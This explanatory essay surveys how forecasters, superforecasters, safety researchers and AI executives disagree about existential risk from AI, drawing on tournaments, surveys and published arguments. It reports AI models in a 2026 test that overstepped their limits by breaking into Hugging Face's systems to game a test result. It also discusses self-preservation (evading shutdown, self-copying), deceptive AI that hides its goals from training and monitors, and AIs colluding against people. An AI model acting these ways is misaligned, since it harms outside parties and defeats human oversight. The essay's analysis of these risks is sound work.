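FRI ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Over several stages, 169 forecasters estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes, explained their estimates and tried to persuade one another (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events unusually well, mostly geopolitical events no more than two years away.

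Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a follow-up study, give the tournament's median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so general pessimism may explain some of the difference. But the gap was much wider for AI, and that gap barely narrowed during the tournament, although FRI rewarded participants for persuasive arguments.

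Superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Their median probability of AI causing extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but the published standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought this figure must be a mistake, but a reply confirmed it. At least half of the superforecasters gave one in a million or less, so a minority with far higher estimates must account for nearly all of the spread.

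The two groups disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive than about what it would do. Both mostly expected it this century, though superforecasters expected it later. FRI asked some participants when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5 percent chance that he would do so by 2050 and a 74.8 percent chance by 2100. Among the five AI experts who answered, the medians were 46 and 87 percent.

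When superforecasters assumed that AGI or a similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 more than quadrupled. The experts' estimates would presumably also rise under that assumption, so disagreement about when such AI will arrive probably explains only part of the eightfold gap between the two groups.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal score. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, made the larger error. This is a reason to discount their confidence that AI will advance slowly, but a single question is weak evidence, and the result doesn't show whether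 a capable AI would want to harm anyone.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten was surprised that experts and superforecasters had failed to converge. He suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Another participant admitted being unprepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. FRI designed its next study partly to test whether more time and better arguments would help.

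### Two months of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. They chose 11 "sceptics" who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. "Sceptic" here means doubtful about catastrophe, not about AI's abilities. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. FRI found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

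Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met members of the other group on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

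| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited governments' response to AI after the release of GPT-4 rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

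Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement. At the end, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. They may have lacked a deeper understanding that takes longer than 80 hours to acquire, but this counts against the idea that superforecasters give low numbers because nobody has explained the problem to them.

### The search for cruxes

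A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. FRI wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, so that people could learn something before 2100 about who was right. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and developed four that took about an hour each.

For every candidate C, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe U would then be. FRI worked out the remaining number, the risk if C didn't happen, from the rule that a person's present estimate must be the average of the two possible later ones:

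P(U) = P(C)·P(U | C) + (1 − P(C))·P(U | not C)

The rule limits how likely a sceptic can think it is that their estimate will rise sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could find effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent. Some version of this question was the best crux on the list for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned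 participant.

The calculation for one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, shows how this works:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. That gap would grow to about 30 points if METR found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. FRI combined their two opinions into a 22 percent chance that METR would find the abilities. The average of the two gaps, weighted by that chance, is about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the crux removes 5.35 percent of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points.

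Even this small expected narrowing of the gap depends on Yael having overestimated the chance of the alarming result, as the combined forecast implies. If Yael's own probabilities are right, the averaging rule requires Yael's forecast to stay, on average, at 22.9 percent. Most of the convergence would therefore come from concerned people becoming less worried after years without bad news, not from sceptics becoming alarmed.

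Some questions would push the groups further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was about whether people on its own side would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to copy other people's views.

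### Supposing that AI succeeds

Forecasters answered several crux questions on the assumption that AI had reached a milestone, much as AI Impacts asked researchers to assume HLMI. Their answers provide a rough test of whether sceptics give low estimates because they doubt AI's abilities. The table gives group medians.

| Event | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned |
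|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a coding milestone by 2030 | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 25% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car by 2030 | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 25% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI, unasked, by 2030 | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| World economy grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.50% | 26% |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 1% | 25% | 1.00% | 25% |

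Sceptics gave the coding and mathematics milestones a higher chance than the concerned group did. They were far more doubtful about the others, especially explosive economic growth, for which the highest sceptic estimate (11.2 percent) was below the lowest estimate in the concerned group (15 percent). But even when both groups suppose the same event, the concerned group's risk estimate is at least 25 times the sceptics' in every row.

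The groups disagreed sharply about whether explosive economic growth would happen. If it did, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise fivefold, to 0.5%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an AI able to transform the economy would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that AI could transform the economy only if people had learned to control it.

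These conditional estimates are shaky because participants made most of them in about ten minutes and may have interpreted the events differently. A sceptic asked to imagine an AI that resists shutdown may picture a harmless technicality, while a concerned participant pictures a fight with the army. None of the events amounts to superintelligence, so the table shows only that large advances short of it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

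### Powerful AI by 2100, but not in charge until 2450

FRI also asked directly about powerful AI, which it defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90 percent chance of existing by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 percent. Since the sceptics thought powerful AI slightly more likely, this forecast can't explain why the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe was more than a hundred times theirs.

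The sceptics did expect AI to take much longer to become dominant. FRI asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". In interviews and written comments, sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay after powerful AI:

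- A "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars.
- Physical skill may take longer to develop than intellectual skill, and an AI would need it to control resources.
- AI may run short of useful training data.
- People might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4 percent chance, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

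Only some of these reasons are doubts about what AI will be able to do. The date of 2450 is also hard to interpret as a forecast of capability. A forecaster could expect enormously capable machines by 2060 and still say that AI will never displace humans, because people would remain in charge of it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow trustworthy AI advisers, or gradually turned themselves into artificial minds.

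The sceptics expected powerful AI this century, but they thought AI far beyond human ability would come later and trusted society to respond along the way. If "powerful" means better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, their views contradict Yglesias's claim that optimists doubt powerful AI is coming. But Yglesias means superintelligence, and many of the sceptics doubted that it would arrive early enough to matter by 2100. One, whom the study calls James, said their view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

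### Longer horizons and milder disasters

Because timing mattered so much, a participant suggested asking about the next thousand years. FRI also widened the list of bad outcomes beyond extinction to include the loss of half the human population to misaligned or misused AI, and a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When at least one bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
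|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30 because each is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) correctly concluded from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The two groups nearly agree on that question because it includes milder outcomes and covers a longer period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. Adding the milder outcomes, still by 2100, cuts the ratio to less than five but widens the gap to 27 points. Extending the period to 1,000 years then reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points.

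The choice of outcome matters because many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard even for an AI that killed a great many people. The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group gave 32 percent, so whether a few people in remote places would survive is only a small part of the dispute.

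### Why powerful AI did not alarm the sceptics

The two groups differed most over the goals a very capable AI would have. Concerned participants thought, based on instrumental convergence, that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to remove humans, either as rivals or to use their resources. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no strong reason to think them likely. They argued that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human data might pick up human values.

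A sceptic called Gus combined several of these views. Gus put the chance that a superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15 percent, an intermediate figure that Gus thought some fellow sceptics would find high. Gus's overall estimate of the risk was very low only because Gus also doubted that scaling up existing models would lead to superintelligence by 2100, and allowed for the possibility that a hostile superintelligence would fail to carry out its plan. Another sceptic took it for granted that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, but was calm about this because they expected training on human data to give it "somewhat pro-human" values.

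Participants also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needed explaining. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiply their probabilities. Many in the concerned group instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose extinction takes five independent failures, each with a 30 percent chance. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If survival instead takes three independent successes, each with a 70 percent chance, the probability of survival is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, and the risk is about 66 percent. The two risks differ by a factor of more than 250, even though each step in these invented examples has a moderate probability.

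Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to broader habits of thought. Sceptics usually started from the observation that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real-world evidence. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

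Some forecasters who gave low extinction risks were still concerned. Gus, a sceptic, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic thought that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25 percent chance.

### What 22 people can show

FRI chose people who put the risk below 1 percent and people it expected to put it above 10 percent, leaving out everyone in between, so the gap between the two groups is not evidence that opinion in general is polarised. Views also varied widely within each group. The sceptics' first estimates differed by a factor of 30 million, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that they were measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not two.

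The study shows that some people expect powerful AI but see little extinction risk, but it can't show how common that combination is. The median among the 11 sceptics was 90 percent, so at least six of them gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance or better by 2100. Even if FRI had drawn the 11 at random from everyone who sees little risk, six out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent. In fact, most were superforecasters whose explanations had impressed FRI or other participants, and they read a good deal about AI risk as part of the project. Someone who gives the risk little thought might well rate it low because they think AI is hype.

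A study of podcast guests is consistent with the finding that the dispute is about what AI will do. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments by leading proponents and critics of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, including what intelligence is and whether people can control it, rather than about moral values. The guests are no more representative than FRI's participants, but they were not chosen for their extinction estimates.

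### A panel that answers more than once

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project that FRI began that year, with monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts' separate samples cannot.

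In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

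The median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between those years. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century, with a median year of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected AGI later than the experts did, though that question used a different test of AGI and few people answered it.

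The clearest evidence of change comes from a question that FRI asked in mid-2025 and again in 2026. Panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about 74 percent of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent raised it by more and 11 percent lowered it by more.

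Recent progress has been fast relative to the panel's forecasts. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

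*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected that an early panel question offered only slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for people who thought even the slow scenario was too fast. They would have had to choose it anyway, so the answers don't separate the strongest doubters of AI capability from people who expected slow progress.

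The 2026 survey also measured expectations of benefit and harm, but not in a way that tests Yglesias's claim. About 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Superforecasters, the more optimistic of the two expert groups, also expected AGI slightly sooner. But both groups' median dates for AGI fall after 2046, when the 20 years end, so much of this optimism may be about the period before AGI arrives. FRI's account of the survey also doesn't compare each person's AGI forecast with their expectation of harm, or report whether the 15 percent who came to expect much more from AI also became more afraid of it.

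## How people who expect powerful AI differ about its danger

Few AI safety researchers doubt that powerful AI will exist, because few people spend their careers on the dangers of a machine they never expect to be built. Such doubt can therefore explain little of any disagreement among them about its danger. If believing in powerful AI were enough to make people think catastrophe likely, nearly all of these researchers should give high estimates.

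### Two surveys of people who work on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and several research groups. Forty-four replied, according to his *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, respectively.

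Bensinger published a scatter plot with one point per respondent, the research question on the horizontal axis and the intentions question on the vertical. Both axes measure danger, so the plot can't show whether people who believe more in AI's power also fear it more. It does show wide disagreement among people in the same line of work, and the pairs of answers Bensinger quotes range from 2 percent on both questions to 98 and 96 percent. The respondent who answered 2 percent said this wasn't because they doubted AGI, which they thought about 94 percent likely. Dividing 2 percent by 94 percent gives a risk of about 2 percent conditional on AGI, so at least one person working on AI risk was close to "powerful and safe".

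Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim much like his research question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58 percent) did so.

The wording probably raised the answers, since even a wonderful future counts as a drastic loss if it could have been far better. One respondent who answered 50 percent on the intentions question said a narrower reading would lower that answer to about 15 percent.

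A more recent survey allows a better comparison because it also covered AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, in February 2026. Fifty-nine of them agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

| | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
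|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

One person put the risk at 5 percent and another at 95. Doubt about AGI can't account for much of this spread, because everyone gave AGI at least an even chance by 2045 and the risk question covered the period to 2100. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation between expected date and risk was only −0.25, which would account for about 6 percent of the variation. With 59 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to −0.48. It might be stronger in a group that included people who expect AGI in 2100 or never.

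The most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, with a smaller cluster at 50 percent and above. Nine people gave 70 percent or more, which is too few to establish a separate camp, especially since 50 is a popular round number.

The question also covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to devote more resources to the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards devoting less to the danger of AI seizing power for itself. Some who gave high risk estimates may therefore worry less about Yudkowsky's scenario than about a permanent dictatorship.

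Readers objected that the survey understated how much opinion varies. People who think AGI is a century away seldom become AI safety leaders, and people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and don't attend such meetings. One person in these circles guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

Another reader pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave an 80 percent range for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195, far wider than the survey's range for AGI. A reply noted that this range reflects one person's uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. The reader then offered a better comparison, AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. AI experts in general disagree widely about dates. But the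 safety leaders agree about when AGI will arrive, so their disagreement about risk must come from something else.

### Why some expect little danger

AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They expect people to keep control even of AI more capable than humans.

Pope and Belrose argue that developers can do things to an AI that no employer can do to a worker. Developers can read every number inside the network, and training changes those numbers directly. They can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time so that it can't adapt to being tested. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, but Pope and Belrose think training would tend to overwrite such a desire in an AI. Each generation of controllable AI could then help people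 control the next.

Critics mostly attack that last step. Even if every AI smarter than humans would betray us if it could, and did useful work only because monitoring kept it from doing harm, people might still get a good deal of safety research out of it. But once AIs take on work that people can't check, the monitoring fails, and so does the plan to use each generation to control the next. That plan needs AIs that share our goals, which are harder to build than AIs that behave well when monitored.

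Other people could also use the same AIs to build more powerful ones in the meantime. Whether that is fatal depends on whether solving alignment takes less work than building an AI that nobody can control, and nobody knows whether it does.

Another objection is that Pope and Belrose are describing language models, and that an AI that keeps learning after deployment soon differs from the system its developers tested. Belrose has denied that the argument depends on language models, and replied that developers can include this kind of learning in their tests.

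An incident in July 2026 bears on the claim that AI is easy to control. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of them got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had all the access to its models that Pope and Belrose describe. However, it had deliberately made at least one of them less likely to refuse requests, and the models seem to have been pursuing a good test result rather than power. The incident makes control look difficult in practice, but it doesn't show that training produces AIs with hidden hostile goals. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios'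 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Marc Andreessen rejects an earlier step in the argument for danger. In 2023 he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He considers it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill us, because it did not evolve a drive to survive as animals did. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI without an evolved drive may still seek resources or resist being shut down because that makes its task easier to finish. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into systems to finish a test.

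Robin Hanson agrees that AI will eventually transform the world, but he expects the greatest effects much later than most people in this debate do. When AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019, he argued that AI advances through many small improvements, not through a sudden insight. If so, no single system is likely to get far ahead of the others, and people have time to respond. Hanson also tends to think of advanced AIs as humanity's descendants, whose values will drift away from ours as our grandchildren's would, so he is calm about a future that others would call a catastrophe.

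Hanson's timing now looks harder to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Even if Hanson is right that progress consists of many small improvements, automated research could make them in months instead of decades.

### Why others expect moderate danger

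AI Impacts interviewed Hanson and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah for a series on why some researchers were relatively optimistic about AI safety. Shah gave a 90 percent chance that AI systems would be safe without any additional intervention, mainly because he thought developers would probably fix problems as they came up. Christiano gave this reason too. Everyone in the series expected AI to improve without a sudden jump.

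Shah and Christiano don't rule out that an AI could have dangerous goals, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about whether people will notice and correct the problem in time. Researchers at MIRI tend to think that human-level AI could arrive suddenly, and that developers will patch over failures and release the system again. Much of this dispute is about how institutions will behave, which economists or sociologists may be better placed to judge than computer scientists. Shah and Christiano both said they could change their minds after seeing how institutions handle safety problems.

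By 2026 there was some evidence on both sides. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the heads of rival companies called for slower progress. But Amodei acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his company. Developers noticed the failures, as Shah had expected, but only after their models had attacked outside organisations.

"Optimist" is an odd word for Shah, who thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI would not be safe by default. One reader worried that the word would make people assume Shah thought the danger was too small to bother with. In 2023, Christiano gave a higher figure, a 10 to 20 percent chance of a deadly takeover.

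In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33 percent, though he admitted that he goes back and forth more than he can justify. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI could become clever enough to invent a weapon that kills everyone, and that it could want to. But he expects weaker AIs to come first, some of them as clever as the greatest human scientists and at least partly cooperative. These could work on alignment and defences with plenty of computing power and human help, while an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would have to work in secret. He therefore thinks that an AI able to work out how to prevent such an attack with people's help will probably come before one able to kill everyone while people try to stop it.

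The pessimists' best reply is that the AIs helping with alignment may be deceptive. Alexander imagines an AI that people trained to bake cakes but whose real goal is to make a strange crystal of sugar and fat. If it is clever, it will bake excellent cakes and wait, because people would notice the crystals and retrain it. If people then ask AIs like this one to solve alignment, they will get a convincing but wrong solution.

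Alexander lists six questions on which the answer turns:

- How single-mindedly will the intermediate AIs pursue a goal? If AIs become fully single-minded at an IQ of about 150, he expects us to die. If it happens at 1,000, he expects us to muddle through.
- Will AIs cooperate with each other against humans? A sugar-crystal AI might join forces with a protein-crystal AI, but it might also strike a deal with us.
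- How much easier is it to check a solution to alignment than to find one? Many people can use calculus that only Newton could invent. But many people also used Newton's theory of gravity, and it took Einstein to see that it was subtly wrong.
- How hard is it to build a weapon that kills everyone and leaves the AI with working power stations?
- Will AI improve gradually, or jump past the level at which it could help us?
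- If people catch a few treacherous AIs, will they suspect the others?

Two people who agree completely about whether powerful AI will exist could still put the risk at 5 and 90 percent, because they could answer these questions differently. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence on the second and last questions. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, which is bad news about AIs cooperating with each other. But these agents were working on related tasks, so they had less to bargain over than two AIs with different goals would. The alarm that followed is better news, because people did suspect the other AIs.

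Scott Aaronson gave a far lower figure, about 2 percent, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote in 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He mocked colleagues who keep explaining what AI will never do, so he wasn't relying on the technology stalling. He disputes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about making paperclips. Aaronson grants that such a mind is possible but thinks it would take some effort to create. He believes education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he sees the Second World War as a rough test of the thesis, in which the more moral side attracted the better scientists. He also thinks it plausible that AI will transform civilisation while remaining a set of tools that can't plot anything.

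Aaronson's evidence all comes from humans, who start with a capacity for sympathy that education can develop. This weakens his argument, because a machine could understand human morality without caring about it. He anticipates this objection and replies that ChatGPT, like humans, doesn't pursue a single goal, so future AIs may have partial or changeable goals.

Aaronson's 2 percent also covers only the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He gives a much higher chance to an existential catastrophe of some kind in the coming century, and he expects AI to be involved in it somehow because he expects AI to be involved in everything. If he had answered the safety leaders' question about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, his number would have been well above 2 percent.

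Aaronson has since become more worried. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update". He was still due to debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares, so he evidently didn't regard the matter as settled.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

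Currier quotes a New York Times article in which Yudkowsky told the reporter that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him. Yudkowsky and Soares want all development of powerful AI to stop.

People who think powerful AI would be very dangerous argue that developers train an AI rather than choosing its goals line by line. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in tests. Almost none of those goals, they argue, would let humans survive if something much smarter than us pursued them. Most new technologies fail several times before they work, but people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone, so the first attempt has to succeed.

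Critics disagree most about how single-minded such an AI would be. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that an AI will focus obsessively on one narrow goal. In the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, someone objected to his claim, calling this a "carefully argued conclusion" and not an assumption. In Alexander's version of the argument, people can't make a useful AI without training it hard to achieve something, and cleverer creatures seem to pursue goals more consistently. He contrasts ants, which act on reflex, with humans, who at least sometimes plan.

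Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who now works at OpenAI, raised a different doubt in a comment on Aaronson's post. He didn't believe that an AI would behave perfectly for years while secretly waiting to strike, because modern AIs can't do anything perfectly. This argument is good for current systems but weaker for later ones. Also, an AI that occasionally slips will be caught only if somebody notices the slip and understands what it means.

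Other critics think that near-certainty requires too many things to go wrong. One of them gives a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30 percent chance that better methods then fail too. Multiplying these gives about 8 percent, which he lowers further because he expects that a failed attempt would warn people first. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject these probabilities. An AI that hides its real goals would make ordinary training appear to work, mislead the people testing better methods, and avoid giving any warning. Anyone who thinks such an AI is likely has to raise all three probabilities together. Raising them to 95, 90 and 90 percent, for example, gives 77 percent.

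### People who build what they call dangerous

Some heads of AI companies have estimated the danger themselves, even while building the technology as fast as almost anyone. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, has put the risk at around 20 percent, and Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, according to Axios.

In January 2026, Amodei expected AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" soon, perhaps within two years, and thought disaster plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September he was more alarmed. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models, and for outside evaluators to work inside each company.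 In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on what companies and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He objected to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability.

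This is compatible with his 10 to 25 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the world a 75 percent chance of making good choices, and puts the risk at 2 percent if it does and 50 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 1.5 + 12.5 = 14 percent. That person could sincerely say both that powerful AI can be safe and that it is very dangerous. Many disagreements about p(doom) may be about how sensibly other people will behave.

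Amodei gives three reasons to keep building powerful AI despite its dangers: authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are enormous, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that a careful company can influence its rivals to be more careful too. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. A company has more influence when it leads, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

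Sceptics suspect that AI companies' warnings have a commercial motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, while others thought that slowing down was nowhere near enough. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to the tension between the companies' warnings and their fundraising. A warning that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of what an executive believes. Anthropic has begun to let outsiders inspect the company every day, which is a sacrifice, but a much smaller one than giving up the product. A company that is ahead can also benefit when everybody agrees to slow down.

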